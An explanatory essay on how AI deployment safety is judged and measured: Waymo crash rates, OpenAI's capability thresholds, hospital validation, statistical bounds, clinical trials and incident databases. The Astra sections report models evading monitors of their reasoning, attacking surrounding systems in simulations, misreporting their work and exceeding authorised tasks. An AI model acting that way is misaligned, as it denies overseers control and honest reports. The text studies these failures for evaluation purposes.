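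Besides limiting the fleet's mileage, the board can exclude conditions such as dense fog or release the software gradually. A mileage cap works differently from the other two measures. If the system caused one serious injury per ten million miles, a cap of one million miles would reduce the expected number of injuries to 0.1. A mistaken approval would therefore do less harm, but the risk to a passenger on any given trip would not change.

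Waymo withholds the numerical targets, so outsiders can see what it checks but not what it takes to pass. The published wording would fit a target of either 5% or 80% fewer serious collisions than human drivers. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, a summary for the public, acknowledges that companies do not agree on how to establish readiness. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after discussing more precisely which measures to use.

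The people who set the targets and judge the results all work for Waymo. However, the team that writes the safety case is independent of the people who developed the methods, and another internal reviewer checks its work. This should catch honest mistakes, but the public can't use it to judge whether the targets are strict enough. The best evidence for that is the fleet's crash record.

### Capability thresholds

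A company releasing a general-purpose language model has no fixed list of uses to test and no baseline equivalent to the human driver for self-driving cars. Frontier developers therefore start with what the model can do. OpenAI's capability thresholds and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels describe dangerous abilities that call for stronger safeguards. Crossing a threshold doesn't by itself rule out release.

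OpenAI calls its top level for cyberattacks "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI first runs automated tests as proxies for such abilities. A low score can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so the company also uses expert testers and outside evaluations. It treats a model's results in one round of testing as a minimum, because people may get more out of the same model later with better tools. In some cases it has treated a model as over the threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This is sensible, since underestimating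 a dangerous model could do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards.

However, a capability threshold covers less than Waymo's collision forecast, which estimates how often its cars will crash. OpenAI's cyber threshold describes only what a model could do, so the company must still judge how well its safeguards will stop people, or the model itself, from doing it. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that leaves much to the judgement of the people applying it.

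### Two versions of Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made two release decisions with opposite outcomes. The first concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of attack skills, but it might have seen those problems in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

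OpenAI released Astra two days later. In the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, it said the model would go first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Only a small group of testers would initially get its most advanced cyber abilities.

The safeguards had to deal with two hazards: people using Astra for attacks, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. For the first hazard, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds automated filters and stricter limits for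 accounts it considers high-risk.

OpenAI guards against unauthorised actions by training the model to respect limits and by using monitors that check its written reasoning and its actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, discloses a weakness in the monitoring. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI responds that Astra is less likely to misbehave in the first place. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This may well justify the release, but the case for safety now depends more on the model's good behaviour because the monitoring is less reliable.

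Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt or stop legitimate users' harmless tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The second decision, at the end of September, was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than the previous model. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying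 within permitted limits.

OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because it had a new dangerous ability. A model can therefore fail OpenAI's review without crossing another capability threshold. It can also pass after crossing one, as GPT-6 Astra did. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is decent evidence that the company's tests can stop a product it wants to sell, but weaker evidence that the standard is right. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders can't tell from this where the bar is or how far short the model fell.

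Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, less than two months later. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*, OpenAI tightened its limits on risky cyber requests and said Astra was its first publicly released model to rate "High" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

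### The hospital's own check

Deployers also run their own checks. In the hospital process that Wells and colleagues describe, the manager who wants an AI tool first fills in a form stating the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the worst case and the existing evidence. A data scientist then goes through ten screening questions. If any answer suggests a risk, the tool gets an in-depth review. About half of the tools screened so far have passed as low-risk.

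In an in-depth review, the data scientist and the manager imagine the worst plausible harm and ask whether it would be minor, or whether the way staff use the tool would control it. Like Waymo, the health system doesn't calculate a total risk score. Wells and colleagues say that the data needed for such a score rarely exist, and that a weighted total could hide a serious problem among several good marks.

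Reviewers also decide whether the hospital needs to validate the tool on its own data. They may skip this if the outside evidence is strong, or if the developer's data and setting closely match the hospital's, as might be true for X-ray images. Otherwise they rate the tool high-risk and refer it to the governance committee, which can limit it to a pilot or research study. Wells and colleagues found that many tools arrive without enough evidence to support their use and need further research or a pilot first.

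In a basic local validation, the hospital runs the tool on records of its own past patients, whose outcomes it knows. Suppose the triage assistant correctly flags 95% of seriously ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 10% of patients are seriously ill, as in the vendor's data, then out of 1,000 patients it would flag 95 of the 100 who are seriously ill and 90 of the other 900, so about half of its warnings would be right. At a small hospital where only 2% are seriously ill, the same software would flag 19 of the 20 who are seriously ill and 98 of the other 980, so only about one warning in six would be right. Nurses who get about five false alarms for every real one may stop paying attention to the warnings.

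A local check can also show that the tool works badly for a group of patients who were scarce in the vendor's data, or that the hospital records blood pressure in a format the tool misreads. Local checks are much harder for generative AI, which may give a different free-text answer each time. Wells and colleagues say that hospitals often can't apply the traditional standards to such tools and may have to rely on expert reviews and user feedback.

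Barrett and colleagues say that organisations building on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could include in their own, but that frontier developers do not currently make these available. A hospital, for example, can measure how often the triage assistant is wrong on last year's patients, but it has little means of finding out whether the underlying model has a rare fault that those patients did not trigger.

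### Three thousand clean tests

Rare faults are a problem for developers too, because even a long run of successful tests is compatible with a surprisingly high failure rate. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

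(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a system passes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A system that failed once in 1,000 uses on average would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
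|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true failure rate could be far lower than the bound, even zero, but the tests haven't shown that it is. Whether 1,000 failures in a million uses would be acceptable depends on what a failure does. That rate would be excellent for a tool that suggests meeting times, but it could be disastrous for one that decides which patients with chest pain have to wait.

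Trials are also easy to overcount. If a hospital runs the triage assistant on 10,000 old records and 300 of them belong to seriously ill patients, only those 300 records test for the failure it fears most. Rewording the same thirty questions 3,000 times doesn't produce 3,000 independent trials either. Testing more versions raises the chance that one passes by luck. If a developer tested twenty versions that each failed on average once in 1,000 uses, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed all 3,000 trials.

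Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest safety targets. To show with 95% confidence that a machine has at most one unsafe failure per million hours, engineers would have to run it for about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without an unsafe failure. They can shorten the time by running many machines at once, and they can learn from near misses and simulations, as Waymo does. They also use hazard analysis to find faults that random testing would probably miss.

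The same arithmetic applies to Astra. OpenAI gave the model very difficult tasks along with tempting targets, to see whether it would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests. With 100 tests, the upper bound on Astra's rate would be about 3%, and with 1,000 it would be 0.3%. Either would be a clear improvement on 56%, but Astra might still attack surrounding systems occasionally.

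### When tests don't resemble use

The 3/n bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If they don't, the bound applies only to more tests of the same kind.

Astra's results show how much the choice of test can matter. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra looked much better than Sol in OpenAI's test and much worse in the institute's. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it detected the simulation, a problem that could also affect OpenAI's test. Neither test estimates how often Astra would do this for ordinary customers with the safeguards on. But a buyer who had seen only OpenAI's result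 would have been far too confident in Astra.

Developers often test language models with safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build these benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). The participants gave several reasons why a model that scores well may not be safe in real use.

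People disagree about what counts as harm. A participant who worked on mental health said even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree, and he had needed training sessions and several rounds of labelling to get consistent answers. Another participant thought the disagreement was useful information, since stereotypes differ between countries. She said a benchmark should include the whole range of views instead of forcing agreement. If she is right, a single score can't reflect everyone's idea of harm.

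Harmful content also changes. One participant mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older benchmark would not contain. Another described trying to keep up with online communities that repeatedly found new ways round safeguards. Publishing test prompts shortens their useful life, because developers may train later models on them. One participant said a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, and he gives his datasets an estimated expiry date.

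Only one of the five participants who had published a benchmark updated it regularly. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. Updating takes time and money, and they often didn't know whether anyone was using their work. Participants in industry didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on user logs, user feedback and people who deliberately tried to make the system misbehave, and they could keep adjusting these methods as the product and its users changed.

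The study had only five participants, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts and social media, so it can't show how common these practices are. But the participants are well placed to know the weaknesses of benchmarks, and they had little obvious reason to play down their own work. Li and colleagues want developers to connect benchmarks to systems in use, so that new kinds of failure lead to new tests. They also want companies to publish more about their internal evaluations. Companies may currently rely least on the tests that outsiders can inspect.

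### When deployment begins

All of this assumes that testing comes before exposure to the world. Bloomberg reports that in 2026, AI agents reached outside systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing them. A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent this.

OpenAI's release framework covers models deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. In practice, OpenAI now goes further than the framework. It says that safeguards against unauthorised actions must also apply during development, and it delayed parts of GPT-6.1 Astra's training while it strengthened them. According to the OpenAI safety overview, such a model must pass an evaluation of its behaviour before staff can use it. After further incidents in the autumn, the company paused training of its most capable systems and resumed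 it only after cutting off their internet access. Shelving Astra protected customers but did not remove the risk of using the model inside the company.

It makes sense to ask whether a system is safe to deploy as soon as it can affect anyone outside the test. A self-driving car reaches that point on its first test drive on a public road, even with a person ready to take the wheel. A hospital could run a triage assistant on live patients for months without reaching it, as long as nobody treating them could see the assistant's ratings. The hospital would reach that point the first time a nurse looked at a rating before deciding who should wait.

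## How is it found out whether the outcomes of use are safe?

Once nurses start acting on the triage assistant's ratings, the hospital can track what happens to its patients. Suppose that in the first year 12 of every 10,000 people who arrive get seriously worse in the waiting room. To judge whether the assistant is safe, the medical director also needs to know what would have happened without it.

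### The comparator

"Otherwise" can mean several things. If the rate was 15 when the hospital's nurses worked without AI, the current rate of 12 is an improvement. If the average hospital without AI also has a rate of 12, this hospital is only average. If a department with rested, careful nurses has a rate of 9, a good deal of harm is still avoidable. If the rate was 10 with the previous version of the software, the latest update may have hurt people. All four comparisons can be correct at once. A director deciding whether to keep the assistant mainly needs the first, and whoever approved the update should be concerned about the last.

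Waymo compares its cars with all the human drivers in the places where it operates, to learn how its service changes the status quo. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accept this as an important baseline, but add that having a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe", since the human figures include drivers who are drunk, distracted or aggressive.

The alert, sober driver in Waymo's collision avoidance tests sets a higher standard, but Waymo can't easily turn that model into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that condition. Insurance records allow a comparison with an intermediate standard, drivers of the newest cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population over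 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These figures imply that drivers of the newest cars have about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general, so the stricter comparison made little difference to Waymo's result.

A comparison with the previous version can also be hard to interpret. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), a new release met the acceptance criteria but did worse than its predecessor in one group of tests with pedestrians crossing the road. Many pedestrians would still prefer the new release, because it braked earlier and harder, while the old one braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian.

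### Waymo's crash rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. An injury crash is one in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
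|---|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The overall rate corresponds to about 182 crashes. Allowing for chance variation in a count of that size, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, or a reduction of 79% to 85% if the benchmark is exactly right. Chance therefore can't explain the result. A misleading benchmark would be a bigger problem, and the benchmark depends on several choices.

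Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the fleet operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to judge. Dense districts usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so the researchers weight each part of a county by its share of Waymo's driving. They also correct for crashes not reported to the police. By a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which would make the true number about 47% higher than the police count. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

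Because of the weighting, the benchmark also changes when the fleet drives in different areas. A copy of the page stored in February 2026 listed Waymo's rate as 0.74 injury crashes per million miles, 81% below the benchmark of 3.97. With data to March, Waymo reported 0.71 against a benchmark of 3.91. In San Francisco, the benchmark fell from 7.91 to 6.71 between the February and June editions, perhaps because more of the driving took place in quieter areas. Easier roads may therefore explain part of the recent fall in Waymo's own crash rate.

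Counting crashes for one group and crashed vehicles for the other can also distort the comparison. When two human drivers hit each other, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. When a Waymo hits a human-driven car, only one of the vehicles belongs to Waymo's fleet. Waymo notes that Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make its fleet look much worse than it is.

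The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist sets out good practice for such studies and is on its way to becoming an international standard. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers following the checklist should match crashes and mileage for geography, road type, operating conditions and the range of conditions the system is designed for. They should also reconcile differences in crash reporting and give crashes per mile, not miles per crash. Waymo says its method complies, which is some reassurance, but the checklist isn't a fully independent standard because its lead author, Scanlon, also led the work on Waymo's benchmarks.

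Matching has limits too. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. None of its current cities gets much snow, so the results don't show how the cars would do on a snowy road in Minnesota. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also cite as a limitation that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance, and that critics want more independent evaluations.

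Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release, and it doesn't treat a low crash rate as proof that they are. The crash record combines many software releases, so a bad one could go unnoticed. At the current average rate, a release that drove five million miles would have about three injury crashes. It would have six or more about one time in eight by chance alone, so even a doubling of the rate would be hard to detect.

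### An independent count

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, studied driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. To make the crashes comparable with those of human drivers, they removed Waymo crashes that a human probably wouldn't have reported, rather than estimating how many crashes humans fail to report.

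Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government during this period. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes from all companies. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. They counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which makes the companies' records look worse.

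Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was about 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes known to have caused a nonfatal injury, it was 81% lower (ratio 0.19, 0.11 to 0.32). In seven more Waymo crashes, it was unknown whether anyone was hurt. If someone was hurt in all seven, Waymo's injury crash rate would still have been about 72% lower.

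The 81% is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, but the two studies use very different human benchmarks. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human injury rate at 1.27 crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's latest benchmark. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the difference. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo does better than humans on either benchmark, but the direction of the result is more certain than its exact size.

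The injury figures also depend on how many people are in the cars, not only on driving skill. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%. This is a good reason to think that empty cars explain only part of the difference. For outcome safety, having fewer people in a crash is also a real benefit, because fewer can be hurt. Teoh and colleagues point out, however, that robotaxis could reduce or cancel this benefit by adding traffic. At Waymo's reported rates, the fleet would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before total injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi ride taken instead of the subway replaces no driving, so every mile adds some risk.

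Both studies depend on mileage that Waymo supplies, since no federal rule requires companies to report it. But Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to erase the 82% reduction. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside can tell how often their vehicles crash. Researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes each company has, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files federal crash reports. This method doesn't give crash rates, however. A company could have an unusually small share of its crashes at intersections simply because it has so many crashes of other kinds.

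### Taxi drivers in New York

In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans argued that Waymo was comparing its robotaxis with the wrong drivers, because robotaxis in New York would mostly replace professional Uber, Lyft and taxi drivers. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* claimed that the city's for-hire vehicles had serious crashes at one-fourteenth the rate of the average vehicle there. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported the main result, that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times that of the for-hire fleet.

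The researchers soon retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's crash data. Their figures no longer support any conclusion, but the argument for comparing robotaxis with the drivers they would replace is still good. Vital City, a New York policy publication, considers it an open question which is safer.

Even with perfect city data, the ratio of 1.5 would have been weak evidence, because it rested on only three Waymo crashes. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from about 0.6 to 8.8. Waymo's true rate could therefore have been anywhere from less than a third of the for-hire rate to more than four times that rate.

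Waymo's own results for serious injuries also rest on about three crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The for-hire comparison implied roughly two crashes, and the difference between two and three could be chance. The safer the comparison group, the more miles Waymo needs to show that it is better.

### Three hundred million miles

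Deaths are even rarer. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but at the human rate they would have expected only about one. Human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash.

The 3/n bound for tests without a failure also applies to miles without a death. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no worse, its upper bound must be at most that figure:

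3/n ≤ 1/100,000,000, so n ≥ 300,000,000 miles

This assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 470 million miles, and two to about 630 million. Showing that a fleet is modestly safer than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate were 20% lower, it would need to drive roughly five billion miles before its record was likely to show this. By then it would have been involved in about 43 deaths, compared with an expected 54 for human drivers over the same distance.

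Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to judge deaths separately, so for now it counts them among serious injuries. Serious injuries are a reasonable substitute, since the same kinds of crashes often cause both. But a system could prevent most injuries and still have a rare fault that kills people, and the combined figure might not show this for a long time.

The same problem arises in medicine. If the triage assistant caused one extra death per 100,000 patients, a hospital that sees 50,000 patients a year would have an average of one extra death every two years, and it would almost certainly never be able to identify the cause from its own records.

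### Breast screening in Sweden

Journeys are not assigned at random to Waymo or human drivers, so there may always be some difference that the researchers failed to adjust for. In medicine, researchers can often avoid this problem with a randomised trial, in which they assign patients at random to care with or without the AI system. With enough patients, the two groups should be similar in every other way, including ways that nobody has measured.

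The Swedish MASAI trial used this method to study AI in breast cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, about 53,000 women had this standard reading and another 53,000 had an AI-supported reading. The software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, two read those with the highest, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

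Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. False alarms occurred in 1.5% of the women screened with AI support and 1.4% of those screened without it, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

These are good results, but finding more cancers doesn't necessarily mean women are better off. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and treating them does harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Many are aggressive cancers or ones that a radiologist missed.

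Gommers and colleagues published those results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. This is a 12% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore supports the claim that AI-supported screening is about as safe as the standard method, with much less work for radiologists, but it doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

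The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, when they would have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. It will take years to learn how many fall into each group. Learning whether fewer women die will take longer and probably require more women than MASAI had. The comparison is also specific to how mammograms are read in Sweden, so a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram would need a different one.

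### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that runs on an OpenAI language model. It checks clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. Korom and colleagues, from Penda and OpenAI, studied its effects in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) by comparing 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others didn't.

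Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is stronger evidence than a test on invented cases, because the clinicians were treating real patients and could ignore the tool. But Penda encouraged its staff to use it, so a clinic that only installed the software might see less benefit.

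The effect on patients was much less clear. At follow-up, about 3.8% in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The errors may still have been important. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if the clinician makes a mistake, so preventing many errors may change the outcome for only a few patients. But 16% fewer diagnostic errors may not mean 16% less harm, since the tool may mostly catch the errors that matter least.

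If the true rates were 3.8% and 4.3%, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if patients of the same clinician tended to have similar outcomes. Researchers can show a reduction in errors with far fewer patients, which is one reason studies of medical AI so often don't go on to test whether patient outcomes improve.

A hospital could run its own trial of the triage assistant by switching it on for randomly chosen shifts. The director would then know that a mild flu season hadn't caused the improvement. She might still have to measure hours of untreated pain instead of deaths, because one hospital has too few deaths to compare.

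### The AI Incident Database

Incident reports can reveal harms that rates and trials miss because nobody thought to count them. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did, compiled largely from news coverage. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents involving many kinds of AI. A developer can search it for failures of similar products and add them to a list of hazards.

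A single incident can change people's minds about a system. In 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues cite this as one of two crashes that were each enough to shut down a company's self-driving programme. Engineers could not have learned from an average crash rate about the danger of moving a car with someone trapped underneath it.

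The database can't show how common such events are, because it doesn't record how often people use each system without trouble. Ten incidents with a chatbot that a billion people use and ten with a tool in three hospitals would look the same. The number of entries also depends on what journalists notice and what volunteers submit. An increase could mean that AI is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention to it.

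*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to supply the missing figure for self-driving cars by dividing incidents in the database by 23.4 million test miles in California. The result is 1.67 incidents per million miles. Its similarity to the national rate for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, means very little because the two rates are calculated so differently. The incidents include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report, and some happened outside California, while all the miles were driven inside it. The human figure also counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles.

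The attempt does show why mileage matters. Monthly incidents rose very slightly over the years, while incidents per mile fell in the period with mileage data. Neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change, but someone looking only at the count could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Official reports have some of the same weaknesses, even where the law requires companies to file them. In June 2025 the American road safety regulator raised the damage threshold for reporting self-driving car crashes, so the number of reports could now fall even if the cars don't improve.

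Slow or diffuse harms seldom enter an incident database, because nothing happens on a particular day to report. If the triage assistant makes patients who speak little of the local language wait ten minutes longer, none of them will know, and no newspaper will write about it. The same is true of a clinician who gradually loses the ability to work without AI, or of thousands of people who each get slightly worse advice from a chatbot. A scandal may eventually reveal such a harm, but the database could then record it as one incident, however many people it affected. To find these harms earlier, a hospital has to look for them, for example by comparing waiting times between groups of patients.

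| Method | What it can detect | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing rates | Differences in fairly common harms across a large population; rarer harms once there is enough use | Harms that nobody records; a single bad release among many; effects of differences that researchers couldn't adjust for |
| Randomised trial | Whether the system caused a change in the outcomes measured, in the setting studied | Very rare harms; effects that appear after the trial ends; results in other settings or with later versions |
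| Incident reports | New kinds of failure, including rare and surprising ones | How often harm occurs; whether the alternative would be better; slow or diffuse harms |

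## When do the two kinds of safety come apart?

The triage assistant may or may not be acceptable to deploy, and patients may or may not suffer more harm once nurses start using it. All four combinations are possible.

| | Patients come to no more harm than before | Patients come to more harm than before |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to deploy | The assistant passes its tests, nurses check its ratings, and fewer patients get worse in the waiting room | The assistant passes its tests, but nurses stop looking at patients it has rated low |
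| Not acceptable to deploy | Fewer patients get worse overall, but the assistant regularly underrates small children | The assistant underrates heart attacks, and more patients die |

A single death doesn't prove that approving the system was wrong, because the approval accepted some risk. If a hospital accepts one avoidable death per 100,000 patients and its estimate is exactly right, there is still a 63% chance of at least one such death among the first 100,000. The two kinds of safety diverge when harm is more frequent than the people who approved the system allowed for, or is of a kind they never considered. Luck can also hide a bad decision, since a hospital that skipped every test could still have few avoidable deaths in its first year.

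### Six ways to cause harm

Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm. Three involve intentional harm and three involve unintentional harm.

| Mechanism | Example | Can tests of the system alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people | Not as a fault, because the system works as its developer intended |
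| Misuse: a user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends | Users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings | Partly. Testers can learn what the system will do for a malicious user, but not how many such users there will be |
| Attacks: someone tampers with the system or gets round its safeguards | Prompts that made ChatGPT give instructions for crimes | Partly. Testers can try the attacks they know about |
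| AI failure: the system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated the hours of home care for disabled people | Often, if the tests resemble real use |
| Failure of human oversight: the people supervising the system don't correct it | Reviewers accepted false accusations of cheating in an English test | No. The test has to include the supervisors |
| Integration harm: a working system doesn't suit its setting | Starbucks' scheduling software gave staff unpredictable hours | No. Someone has to study the setting |

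Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to check that these mechanisms fitted newer cases. AI failures were by far the most common cause, contributing to 89 incidents (about 45%). Another 48 (24%) were either harm by design or misuse, but too little was known about the systems to say which. The shares of the six mechanisms overlap because one incident can have several causes.

Better testing could therefore prevent a lot of harm. The Arkansas algorithm mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy and gave wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A modest set of test cases with known answers would probably have exposed it before anyone lost care.

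But 45% is a share of reported incidents, not of all harm, and Hoffmann thinks the database may underrepresent less spectacular mechanisms such as integration harm. Tests of the system alone are also least likely to catch these mechanisms.

### The English test

ETS, an international testing organisation, ran an English test for immigrants who had to prove their language skills to the UK government. Some candidates might have sent a better speaker in their place, so ETS used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on several recordings. Two members of staff had to agree before a result flagged by the software could be invalidated.

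Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. The reviewers nevertheless classified more than half of these tests as invalid and the rest as questionable. ETS gave the list of invalid tests to the government, which cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

A flag that almost everyone receives is almost useless as evidence. Suppose a fifth of the candidates had cheated and the software had caught all of them. With 97% of recordings flagged, a flagged candidate would have a 20.6% chance of having cheated, compared with 20% for a candidate picked at random. The reviewers would have needed strong evidence of their own to invalidate more than half of the flagged results.

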